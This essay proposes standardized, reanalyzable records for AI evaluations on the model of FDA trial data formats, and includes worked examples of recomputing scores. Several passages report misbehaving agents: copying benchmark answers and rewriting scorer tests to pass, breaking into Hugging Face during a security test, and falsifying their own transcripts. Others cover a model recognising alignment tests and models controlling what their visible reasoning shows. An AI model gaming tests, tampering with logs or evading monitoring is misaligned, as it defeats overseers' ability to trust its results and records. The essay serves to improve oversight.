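A small example shows why a published score isn't enough. In this invented test, a model has to fix five software bugs:

| Task (invented) | Score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The model fixed the bug |
| 2 | 1 | The model copied a published fix from the web |
| 3 | 0 | The model's fix didn't work |
| 4 | 0 | The fix worked, but the scorer's test was wrong |
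| 5 | 0 | The connection failed before the model could answer |

The developer reports a score of 40 percent. Excluding task 5, which the model never got to try, raises it to 50 percent. Correcting task 4 as well raises it to 75 percent, and failing task 2 because its answer was copied lowers it to 50 percent. A reader can't work out these figures from the reported score alone. A list of scores and errors would be enough to exclude task 5, but finding the problem in task 4 requires the model's answer and the scorer's test, and finding the copied answer in task 2 requires the transcript.

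Rerunning a test doesn't establish what happened the first time. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older model with published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The scores differed because they came from different harnesses, the software that runs the test.

### What one harness saves

Inspect is AISI's open-source evaluation framework. It saves each run as a single log, in a file ending in .eval or .json. Batzner and colleagues describe its main parts:

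| Part of the log | Contents |
|---|---|
| eval | The task, dataset, model, software versions and settings |
| plan | The steps the harness follows to get an answer |
| samples | A detailed record of each attempt at each task |
| reductions | Combined scores for tasks, used when there are several attempts |
| results | Each scorer's overall figures |
| stats | The start time and summary counts |

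The "samples" part is the most useful for recomputing a score. It holds the messages between the harness and the model, including tool calls and the tools' output. It also holds the correct answer, the score, the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), the reason the attempt stopped and any error details. In the invented test, the sample for task 2 would contain the web page the model copied from, and the sample for task 5 would contain the connection error. Averaging the five sample scores would reproduce the 40 percent in "results".

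The log can also show which version of a model took the test. A tester might request "gpt-4o-mini", a name that can refer to different versions over time, while the samples record that "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18" replied. If another model did the scoring, the log can include that model's name and the instructions it received. But a reviewer who wants to rerun a custom scorer needs its code as well as the log.

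Other harnesses arrange the same information differently. HELM, from Stanford University, splits the record of a run across four or five files. The lm-eval-harness, from the research group EleutherAI, produces item-level data (a separate record for each question or attempt) only if the tester turns on sample logging. A program written for Inspect logs can't read either format, so an outsider comparing the three has the same problem as an FDA reviewer who received each company's data in its own layout.

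### One format for results from many places

Every Eval Ever translates these logs, and scores from papers and leaderboards, into one format. It comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers. They consulted about 150 people on the design, including benchmark creators and harness developers. (A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks.) Each run has an aggregate record, with these main fields:

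| Field | Contents | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| evaluation_id | An identifier for the run | Yes |
| retrieved_timestamp | When someone created the record | Yes |
| evaluation_timestamp | When the test ran | No |
| source_metadata | Who reported the result, and their relationship to the model's developer | Yes |
| eval_library | The harness and its version | Yes |
| model_info | The model, with optional details of the service or software that ran it | Yes |
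| evaluation_results | The scores, the dataset and how to interpret each score | Yes |
| detailed_evaluation_results | A link to the item-level file | No |

Within each result, another optional field holds the generation settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers.

Information on how to interpret a score is necessary because different calculations can have the same name. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Its formula is

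perplexity = exp(L / N)

where L is the model's total prediction error and N is the length of the text. One evaluation script measures the length in tokens and gets 5.47 for the model Llama-2-7B. Another measures it in words and gets 8.79 for the same model and text. Someone who saw only the two numbers might think that a change to the model had made it much worse.

The item-level file has a row for each task. The row for task 5 in the invented test might look like this, slightly shortened:

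```
{
  "evaluation_id": "bugfix5/example-lab/model-a/1780000000",
  "model_id": "example-lab/model-a",
  "sample_id": "task-5",
  "interaction_type": "agentic",
  "input": {"raw": "Fix the bug in parser.py", "reference": ["..."]},
  "messages": [],
  "evaluation": {"score": 0.0, "is_correct": false},
  "error": "Connection failed before the first reply"
}
```

The evaluation_id links the row to the aggregate record, much as a patient's identifier links SDTM datasets. The row can also include a code calculated from the question and its reference answer, so a program can match the same question across sources that number questions differently. The aggregate record can include the item-level file's row count and a checksum, a code that changes if anyone alters the file.

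When someone submits a record, a program checks that it has the required fields and the right types of data, and that the files it refers to exist. Like the FDA's automatic checks, these don't catch a wrong value in the right field. Maintainers don't edit a record after accepting it, so any correction is a separate, visible step. The repository can keep both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores, each listed with the harness that produced it.

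Converters put Inspect, HELM and lm-eval logs into the format, which sometimes involves analysis decisions. If an lm-eval row has no numeric score, the converter enters 0 and marks the answer incorrect. If an Inspect log has no score for a sample, the converter itself compares the answer with the reference. In a clinical trial, an ADaM dataset would mark a filled-in value as derived. In a converted lm-eval record, a reader who sees a 0 has to check the original metric data, which the converter also saves, to find out whether the model failed or the score was missing.

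### What the repository is missing

By May 4, 2026, the Every Eval Ever repository held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. About 71 percent of the runs came from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers. As a result, much of the collection consists of scores previously published without the underlying logs.

A published score usually comes with few details. Batzner and colleagues found that 98 percent of the results didn't identify the service that ran the model. Large sources dominate that figure, but even when each of the 31 source formats counts equally, an average of only 27 percent of results identified the service, 23 percent gave the temperature, and 23 percent gave the limit on answer length.

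The team reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared each score with the official one. On a benchmark of factual questions, about 92 percent of the scores matched, which is roughly what randomness in the models' answers would produce. On another, the official records for one family of models contained blank answers that had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers. On a third, the two runs used different questions, so they couldn't be compared. The team could see all three differences in the item-level records, but it notes that the format can't always reveal a cause when details of how the model ran are missing.

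Some fields are also still unclear. In July 2026, EvalEval's *Review summary* listed 79 open comments on the format. One contributor pointed out that an average over a set of benchmarks looks identical to a score on a single benchmark, so the contributor's program had to guess which was which. Others disagreed about what "source" means, or asked how to record a system made of several models. Drug companies had similar trouble interpreting SDTM, but they could ask the FDA what it wanted.

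### Records arranged by question

OpenEval organizes its records by question (or "item") instead of by run. Each entry contains a question, every model's response to it, and the scores for each response. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenEval contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. An earlier version of the paper gave 10 million responses and 155,000 items.

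The format keeps the original question separate from the text the model received. A harness may add instructions or worked examples to a question, and these can change the model's answer. Each entry also has fields for the model's settings, its tools, and the material the scorer used.

OpenEval's website shows an entry from WildBench, a collection of real requests to chatbots. A user asks for answers to a list of questions, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview responds, with a temperature of 0 and a limit of 12,000 tokens. GPT-4o scored the response using a checklist that includes whether it answered every question. The score is 0.778, recorded as "wildbench_score_rescaled". It was evidently converted from another scale, but the fields OpenEval lists don't include the original rating or the conversion formula. A reviewer could have GPT-4o score the same response again with the same checklist, but couldn't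 tell whether a different result came from GPT-4o's scoring or the conversion.

### A guide to what is missing

Evaluation Cards are web pages that help people interpret published scores by combining Every Eval Ever's results with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual pairing of a benchmark name and a score with a path of up to five levels. For example, the path for GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" starts with the MATH family of benchmarks, then goes to a collection published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the MATH-500 benchmark, its advanced section, and the accuracy metric. If another company's "MATH" score has a different path, readers can tell that the two scores shouldn't be compared directly.

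Each Evaluation Card has four signals, which cover whether the settings needed to repeat the test are present, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether it can be compared with other scores. EvalEval's *How to use Evaluation Cards* has separate guides for groups such as policymakers and journalists, and invites readers to report wrong numbers.

Ghosh and colleagues examined about 102,000 results and found that 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported a score. When several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold about half the time. In reports on the same tests, developers had filled in none of the settings and outsiders had filled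 in 16.6 percent.

These figures cover only public collections, so the 96.5 percent measures how much developers and testers publish. A developer may still have complete logs on its own computers.

### Which job is worst served

The FDA's formats do three jobs. SDTM holds the collected data, ADaM holds the data prepared for analysis, and the define file describes both. The AI formats cover these jobs unevenly:

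| Format | Collected data | Analysis data | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect log | Messages, tool calls and errors for each attempt | Scores for each attempt, and combined scores | Settings and software versions |
| Every Eval Ever | Optional item-level file | Overall scores, and optional item scores | Standard fields, often blank |
| OpenEval | Questions and responses | Item scores | Settings, scorer and scoring material |
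| Evaluation Cards | None | Published scores only | Benchmark details and warnings about gaps |

Existing formats cover analysis data least well. The first three formats can all store a score for each answer, but none has a standard flag to show whether the answer counted toward the published result, or why it didn't. Suppose the developer of the invented test leaves out task 5 and reports 50 percent. The developer could delete the row, keep it with a score of 0, or write a note in a free-form field. A reviewer's program would have to handle all three, and if the row is gone, the reviewer may not know there was a fifth task. The Anturane trial had the same problem when the company removed patients after they died.

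This may not matter much for a simple exam, where the result is just the average score across all the answers. Agent tests involve more decisions, because testers may give an agent several attempts at each task, stop it when it runs out of time, or discover afterwards that a task was impossible.

The description is better covered in principle, because the formats have fields for it, but people leave those fields blank. Collected data is covered best, provided that the tester uses a harness like Inspect and shares the log.

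### Finding suspicious questions

With item-level data, an outsider can look for bad questions without seeing how any model reached its answers. Jiang and colleagues borrowed two statistics from educational testing. The first is the share of the available marks that models earned on a question, so a high value means an easy question. The second is called discrimination:

r = correlation between models' scores on this question and their total scores on all the others

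If strong models tend to get a question right and weak ones tend to get it wrong, r is high. If r is near zero or negative, models that do well on the rest of the exam are no more likely than others to get this question right, which could mean that the answer key is wrong or the wording is ambiguous.

The team applied this to 567 MMLU questions answered by 66 models from before November 2023. The models earned less than 20 percent of the marks on 144 of the questions, and the average r for those questions was −0.02. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing should earn about 25 percent. Scores below that suggest that some of these questions have a wrong answer key or a misleading option, but a person would have to read them to confirm it.

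MMLU-Pro is a harder exam designed to reduce such errors. The team tested it with 1,000 questions and 72 models from after June 2024. It had a smaller share of questions with low discrimination, but many questions had become too easy. Models earned at least 80 percent of the marks on 373 questions, and another 22 couldn't separate the models at all because every model got the same score. The estimates barely changed when the team used 122 models. However, related models may share mistakes, so 122 models provide less independent evidence than 122 students would.

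Another analysis found that a task in bAbI, an older set of reasoning problems, partly measured something other than reasoning. The task gives facts such as "Wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf", then asks what Emily is afraid of. The team grouped the questions by which models did well on them. One group consisted entirely of the 240 questions whose answer was "sheep", and another contained 326 of the 332 whose answer was "wolf". If the task measured only reasoning, the particular animals shouldn't have affected the grouping. A model's score therefore depended partly on which animals it tended to name, which an overall score couldn't have revealed.

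### Rereading agents' transcripts

Item scores can show that no model passes a task, but a reviewer usually needs transcripts to find out why. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. The team published all the logs, so other researchers can study them without paying for the runs again.

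The researchers then used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks for particular kinds of behavior, and they checked a sample of what it flagged. In eight cases, an agent had found the answer to a web research task in a published copy of the benchmark or in a paper. On other benchmarks, some agents had written plausible results directly into their programs to pass the scorer's tests. These answers could pass, like the copied fix in task 2 of the invented test.

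Other problems made agents look worse. In about 40 percent of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in the test setup, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though some of those agents might have failed anyway. In one benchmark, agents were supposed to leave the answer blank if they couldn't find the information, but the software around the agent included different instructions for reporting this. Some agents wrote an explanation in the answer box and lost marks for it.

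The most serious problem Kapoor and colleagues found was in τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent acts as an airline's customer service representative. The benchmark's code included a ready-made agent whose instructions contained some worked examples, and these were real tasks from the test. They learned this only after paying for the runs, and dropped that agent's results.

Kirgis and colleagues, a team that includes some of the same researchers, later examined τ-Bench Airline more closely, using 13 models. The usual score for this test is pass^k, which estimates how often an agent would succeed in all of k attempts at the same task. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and passes c of them, its score for the task is

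C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The final score is the average over all tasks.

An overall pass rate isn't enough to calculate pass^2, the chance that two attempts at the same task both pass. Suppose two agents each make four attempts at every task and pass half of all their attempts. The first passes every attempt at half of the tasks and none at the others, so its pass^2 is 50 percent. The second passes two of its four attempts at every task. Only one of the six possible pairs of attempts at each task contains two passes, so its pass^2 is about 17 percent.

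The researchers began with tasks that agents passed less than 5 percent of the time, or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. They used these to write instructions for two language models, which judged whether each answer should have passed. The judges saw the full transcript and the official answer, but not the original score. The researchers then checked every task by hand and concluded that 25 of the 50 were faulty:

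| Fault | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The official answer conflicted with the airline's policy | 9 |
| The simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous | 8 |
| The database or the scoring contained an error | 8 |

Leaving out the 25 faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. If all 50 tasks count equally, the average on the faulty ones was about 1.6 percent ((50 × 20.8 − 25 × 40.0) ÷ 25), so agents almost never passed them reliably.

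The new score needs some caution because the search started with tasks that agents rarely passed, and removing such tasks raises the average even if nothing is wrong with them. The case for removing them depends on the manual checks, which are supported by another team having independently found many of the same faults.

The researchers also used the transcripts to measure how often agents gave in when the simulated customer pressed them to break the airline's rules, which the benchmark didn't score. The customer did this in 13 of the 25 sound tasks. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar pass^5 scores.

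Kirgis and colleagues also collected scoring errors that others had found in logs. A bug in HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks, had caused testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percent. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, accepted too narrow a range of answers, so testers underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17 percent. These corrections raised scores, but finding copied answers would lower them, so an outside check can help or hurt a developer's results.

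### Working from a developer's own records

All these studies used public benchmarks or logs the researchers had produced. In August 2026, outside investigators got to examine a developer's internal records. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to analyze the incident.

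Three people produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to METR's opening statement, they spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment. Their investigation mostly covered July 7 to 13. Its scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response.

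METR had two main sources. One was a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. The investigators could answer some questions from these records better than others:

| Question | What the records allowed |
|---|---|
| How many agents used the board? | A count of about 1,200 |
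| How many took part in the attack? | A count of about 700 |
| When did each action happen? | Only an estimate, because the actions had no timestamps |
| Did the recorded commands match the ones that ran? | Not always; about 7 percent of the transcripts contained some false entries |
| Would the main model do the same under other conditions? | No answer, because the investigators couldn't run it |

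The counts come from Redwood Research's copy of the report. They may be slightly low because the investigators estimated they had a little over 90 percent of the board's activity, as the LessWrong post *The agents used better integrity primitives* explains. Most of the transcripts were also missing small parts. OpenAI said it hadn't redacted the transcripts, and METR saw no sign that it had, but METR had no separate records to compare them with.

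The agents under investigation had altered parts of their own transcripts. A reviewer can't detect such false entries by tracing a result back to its source data, just as they can't detect a blood pressure reading that someone invented at the clinic. The alterations METR found were small, but a reviewer who recomputed a score from an altered transcript could get a wrong answer that is consistent with the record.

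The amount of material was another difficulty. In a LessWrong discussion of the report, a reader notes that METR used about $400,000 worth of tokens to analyze the records, at OpenAI's expense. The original plan was for two days, and although OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, they had so little time that they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts. One of those models had played a minor part in the incident, and in at least one case an AI summary understated how deceptive an agent had been. The investigators caught that error by following it up, but they couldn't have reread everything themselves.

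Some commenters objected that OpenAI had set the scope and could decline to invite METR again. Redwood called the exercise an excellent precedent and praised the access to unredacted transcripts. Both points are fair. The missing timestamps were a separate problem that more access wouldn't have fixed. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them in the time available, so METR had to devise a way to estimate them, which it could check against only the 20 timestamps OpenAI had retrieved. A harness can automatically save the time of each action during the test.

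## What an AI developer would have to submit for its tests to be reanalyzed

METR's investigators had to work with whatever records OpenAI had kept. A drug company knows before a trial begins which records the FDA will want, so it can design its forms and programs to produce them. AI developers have no equally detailed list of records to keep. Researchers, government bodies and OpenAI have each recommended items for such a list, and the FDA's system suggests what is still missing.

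### The records

In this table, "proposed" means someone has already recommended the record for AI tests. "Inferred" means the idea comes from the FDA's rules for trials.

| Record | FDA counterpart | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, unaltered transcripts | Completed case report forms | Proposed, but the protection against alteration is inferred |
| A table with a row for each attempt | SDTM datasets | Proposed |
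| A table of final scores and exclusions | ADaM datasets | Partly proposed; a flag in every row is inferred |
| A machine-readable description of every field and scoring rule | Define file | Partly proposed; exact rules for derived values are inferred |
| The scorer's code, with the prompt and version of any model that grades answers | Analysis programs | Proposed |
| Exact versions and settings of the model and harness | Software details in the reviewer's guide | Proposed |
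| A list of all runs, including failed and abandoned ones | Data on each patient in each study | Inferred |

Kirgis and colleagues argue that developers should normally release the logs of their internal tests, with restricted access where necessary. They want each log to include what the grader received, the rubric it applied and its decision. They also point out that an agent's instructions may come partly from the benchmark, partly from the software around the agent and partly from the model's supplier, so it can be hard to reconstruct what text the agent received. An outside tester may not know what the supplier added, but the developer does and can save the full text that reached the model.

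*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that submitting the table of attempts is practical. The model has already produced its answers by the time anyone calculates a score, so the developer would only have to convert, check and upload them, without running the test again. Formats such as Every Eval Ever could already hold most of the rows.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators disclose the formula or code behind a score. They should also give the version and prompt of any model that graded the answers, or the instructions given to human graders. A reviewer who has the answers but not the grading prompt can't tell whether partial answers were supposed to earn credit.

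The settings can change the score a great deal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK government test of hacking skills in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. OpenAI wants reports to give the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards, and the number of turns, tokens and retries allowed. Published results rarely include these details. Reuel and colleagues, who built Evaluation Cards, found that none of the public agent results they collected included the test's plan or its limits.

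The description file would have to be as precise as a good define file. "We excluded infrastructure errors" is as vague as "last non-missing value prior to treatment", because it doesn't specify whether infrastructure errors include timeouts, or crashes that the agent's own program caused by using up the computer's memory.

The list of runs has the least precedent in AI and may be the hardest record to get. A drug sponsor usually has to file an investigational new drug application before starting a trial, so the FDA hears about the trial before there are any results. An AI developer can start a test in minutes without telling anyone. Suppose a model with a true pass rate of 40 percent takes a 100-attempt test five times, and every attempt is independent. The best of the five scores will average about 46 percent. The developer could publish only that run, and all of its records would be genuine.

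Developers also start many runs just to debug the software, and treating those as hidden failures would be unfair. The list could therefore include each run's purpose, entered before the run starts, along with its settings, the number of attempts completed and why it stopped.

### An example with 100 attempts

Suppose a developer gives an agent 100 programming tasks, with one attempt at each, and reports that it passed 40 percent. The numbers are invented. The transcripts and error messages show this:

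| What happened | Attempts | Original score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent solved the task | 34 | 1 |
| The agent exploited the scorer | 6 | 1 |
| The agent failed the task | 50 | 0 |
| The infrastructure failed | 10 | 0 |

The table of final scores might contain these rows:

| attempt_id | raw_score | exploit | error | final_score | include | reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 007 | 1 | N | | 1 | Y | |
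| 023 | 1 | Y | | 0 | Y | Agent rewrote the scorer's test file |
| 061 | 0 | N | | 0 | Y | |
| 088 | 0 | N | Server unavailable | 0 | N | Agent never received the task |

The original score stays in its own column, as an original laboratory result does in SDTM. Three short queries then give three pass rates:

```
select avg(raw_score) from attempts;                        -- 0.400
select avg(final_score) from attempts;                      -- 0.340
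select avg(final_score) from attempts where include = 'Y';  -- 0.378
```

The first pass rate is the reported 40 percent. The second counts the six exploits as failures, which leaves 34 passes in 100 attempts. The third also excludes the ten infrastructure errors, leaving 34 passes in 90 attempts.

| Correction | Field it needs | Record that supports the field |
|---|---|---|
| Count the six exploits as failures | exploit | The transcript and the scorer's code |
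| Drop the ten infrastructure errors | error, include | The harness's error messages |

The second correction is easier to check, because the harness can record a server failure automatically. Deciding whether a success was an exploit takes judgment, much as classifying a death did in the Anturane trial, and the result can depend heavily on that judgment. OpenAI describes a case in which METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that would take a skilled person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the successes and disallowed those that came from exploiting the test. OpenAI recommends showing which successes the evaluators disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on those decisions.

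A developer could also choose its rule after seeing the scores. If it drops the six exploits instead of counting them as failures, the pass rate becomes 34 out of 84, or 40.5 percent, which is slightly higher than before it corrected both problems. The description file should therefore give the date of each rule. It would also help if testers agreed in advance on what agents may do. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recommends standard expectations for each benchmark about which tools and actions are allowed.

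Dropping the ten errors assumes that the agent would have done about as well on those tasks as on the other 90. That could be wrong if long, difficult tasks are more likely to crash. A reviewer can calculate the pass rate under the two extreme assumptions, as FDA statisticians do with missing patient data. The rate is 34 percent if the reviewer counts all ten tasks as failures and 44 percent if the reviewer counts them all as passes.

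### Running the test again

The developer could settle this by giving the agent those ten tasks again, whereas a drug company can't repeat patient 003's eighth week in the blood pressure trial. An outsider with access to the model could even repeat the whole test without relying on the developer's records.

But the answers vary from run to run. If each attempt independently has a 40 percent chance of passing, two runs of 100 attempts will differ by six points or more about four times in ten. Real tests may vary less, because some tasks are always easy and others always hard. If a developer reports 40 percent and a reviewer reruns the test and gets 34, the difference could be chance, or the developer could have counted six exploits as passes. The reviewer can find out which by reading the original transcripts. ISED calls for confidence intervals in almost all evaluations for this reason. In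 its example, a score of 83 out of 100 has a 95 percent interval of 74 to 89.

A rerun also needs the same model. Developers replace old versions, sometimes without changing the model's name. Once the tested version is gone, the records are the only evidence of how it behaved. A developer could keep each tested version available to reviewers for a fixed period, along with the harness and the tools. Even then, if the agent could search the web during the test, a rerun could not fully reproduce the original conditions, because the web will have changed.

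### Incomplete and altered logs

FDA inspectors can compare a sponsor's data with a hospital's charts. The log of an AI test often can't be checked against a separate source, because the same software runs the test and records it.

Logs can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them, especially when many agents work together. *Transect* (2026) reconstructs one attempt at a research task that involved 131 agent sessions. A reviewer could follow a draft from the agent that wrote it to the agents that later read it, but the order of the log entries didn't show how much time had passed, and the reconstruction left out some commands and direct messages. *Transect* recommends that harnesses save what an agent received when it read a file, which version of the file it was, and what each helper agent sent back.

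In the Hugging Face investigation, some agents had put false entries in their own transcripts. The harness could prevent this by writing the log somewhere the agent can't reach. It could also keep a second record of the commands the test computer actually ran, which would serve some of the purpose of a hospital chart. A reviewer could then look for commands that appear in only one of the records.

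Neither step would stop a developer from editing the files later. A checksum can reveal an edit only if it was calculated before the edit and someone other than the developer has a copy. The harness would therefore have to send the checksum to an outside body as soon as the run ends. Even then, the checksum shows only whether the file has changed since, so it can't reveal a false entry that an agent made during the run. These safeguards are inferences from the FDA's inspections and the Hugging Face case, and they would need testing.

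A complete transcript can still leave out the model's reasoning. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

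In one of OpenAI's examples, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, indicated to GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release or lead to the removal of some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 percent of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognized an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples. A reviewer who saw only the answers would have had no reason to wonder whether the model was behaving well because of the test.

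Reviewers need the model's written reasoning much more to check a claim about its motives, such as whether it deliberately did badly, than to check a pass rate. They can see from an agent's actions whether it rewrote the test file. The table of attempts could include a field showing whether the transcript contains the model's full written reasoning, a summary or none, so that reviewers don't take missing reasoning as evidence that the model had nothing to hide.

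### Transcripts that nobody can publish

The FDA receives patient-level data that the public doesn't see, and AI transcripts would often need similar protection. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon may produce usable instructions. Other transcripts may reveal a developer's methods, or include someone's private emails if the agent was working in a real inbox. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test.

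ISED suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to the system's developer. For dangerous datasets, it suggests that evaluators publish how they built and checked the questions, perhaps with some made-up examples. This would help readers understand the test but wouldn't let them recompute a score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* adds options including access for verified researchers, keeping some questions secret, and releasing data after a fixed delay.

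Redaction conflicts with the need for unaltered transcripts. A trial dataset can leave out patients' names because USUBJID identifies each patient, but personal details can appear anywhere in a transcript, so someone has to edit the text. The developer could keep the original under seal and mark each cut in the redacted copy with its length and reason. Attempts with redacted transcripts should keep their rows in the table, or the pass rate will change.

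For the most sensitive tests, reviewers could read the originals on the developer's premises, as METR did at OpenAI. This keeps the files in the building, but the developer controls the reviewers' time and computers and may be able to see what they search for. An agreement could let reviewers bring their own programs and take away tables of results after a check for dangerous content.

A standard format would be especially useful here. Any time METR's investigators spent working out how OpenAI stored its records left less time for investigating the incident. If they had known the layout in advance, they could have written their programs and tested them on invented data before they arrived.

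### Whether to standardize now

The strongest reason to start soon is that lost data can't be recovered. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* says that evaluators routinely discard the detailed evidence once they have an overall score. Drug companies already run into lost data when they convert old trials, and AI developers may no longer have the old model to retest.

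Shared rules should also make results easier to compare, which UK AISI gives as a reason for the best practice guidance that government institutes have begun to agree on. Kirgis and colleagues want logging formats to be compatible so that log analysis becomes reliable and reproducible, though they also see a short-term benefit in variety because it helps the field avoid settling too early on a poor approach.

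Several government bodies are holding back from detailed rules. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which left specific instructions on methods out of its outline for an AI testing standard because those methods are changing so quickly. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to design a custom assessment for each organization. The first best practice document from the international network of government institutes, NAAIMES (2026), excludes agent tests and adversarial testing from its scope, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents.

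The FDA waits at least 24 months before requiring a new format, which would be too long for AI testing. OpenAI notes that many earlier evaluations asked a model a question and judged the answer, whereas current ones have to record tools, memory and long sequences of actions. METR has already changed its set of tasks and moved to a different testing framework, then retested models to keep the results comparable. A format designed around one kind of task could be out of date before anyone had to use it. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting could also encourage gaming, for instance if developers learn to fill in every field without improving the test.

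These objections are stronger against some parts of the submission than others. Nobody knows what agent tests will look like in two years, but each will probably still have attempts, a model version, messages, actions, times and scores. Those could have standard fields now, with room for extra ones, as SDTM has common columns and custom domains. Rules for what counts as an exploit or how to combine repeated attempts could stay specific to each test if the developer writes them down.

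The simplest first step would be to require AI developers to keep their test records, in any documented layout. The FDA also began with access to the data, and had the right to patient-level records for decades before it required SDTM. Allowing any documented layout would also keep AI testers from becoming dependent on an early file format, as the drug industry did on SAS transport files.

### What developers have to provide today

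The European Union has gone furthest toward requiring such records. Its AI Act puts special obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. They can meet these obligations by signing and following a voluntary code of practice, or they can comply in another way. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* is a guide to the code. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations.

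Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signs the code promises to send a report to the Commission's AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market. (The office may allow up to 15 business days more if the developer sends an interim report.) The report must not contain redactions unless national security law requires them. These are its main commitments on test records:

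| Record | Commitment under the code |
|---|---|
| Results | All those relevant to understanding the model's most serious risks |
| Methods | How the developer ran and scored each evaluation, and how it drew out the model's abilities |
| Inputs and outputs | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks |
| Important transcripts | Any that materially affect the understanding of a risk |
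| Retention | A detailed description of the evaluations and results, for at least 10 years after release |

This is much less than the FDA gets. In the 100-attempt example, five random transcripts would include none of the six exploits about 73 percent of the time. The AI Office would need 39 transcripts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behavior such as cheating. The AI Office can ask for "a sufficiently large number" of samples, but it would need to have a reason to suspect a problem or make a habit of always asking.

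The code's definition of reproducibility comes closer to a full submission. Signatories have to ensure that their evaluations are reproducible, and they can show this by giving the AI Office adequate test data, code and documentation, and details of the computing environment. They can use other evidence instead, such as peer review or a successful reproduction by an outsider. The code doesn't specify a layout for any of this.

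Separately from the code, the European Commission's *Article 92* gives the AI Office the legal power to evaluate a model itself. It can do so to investigate serious risks, or when the information it has requested isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including source code, and developers that refuse face fines. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which sets out the procedure, took effect on August 10, 2026.

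The EU's AI Office can test the model but doesn't routinely receive complete test records, whereas the FDA's drug center receives the data from every patient but doesn't test drugs. The AI Office will also need people to do the work, and the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

In Britain and the United States, developers cooperate with government testers voluntarily. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes testing partnerships with CAISI and UK AISI, which OpenAI says led to improvements in its systems. OpenAI has also given METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning since GPT-5. These arrangements can give testers better material than the EU code guarantees, but a company may later stop sharing its records.

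Three proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, by the news outlet Transformer. None was law as of December 4, 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might be able to read sensitive transcripts without taking copies away. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
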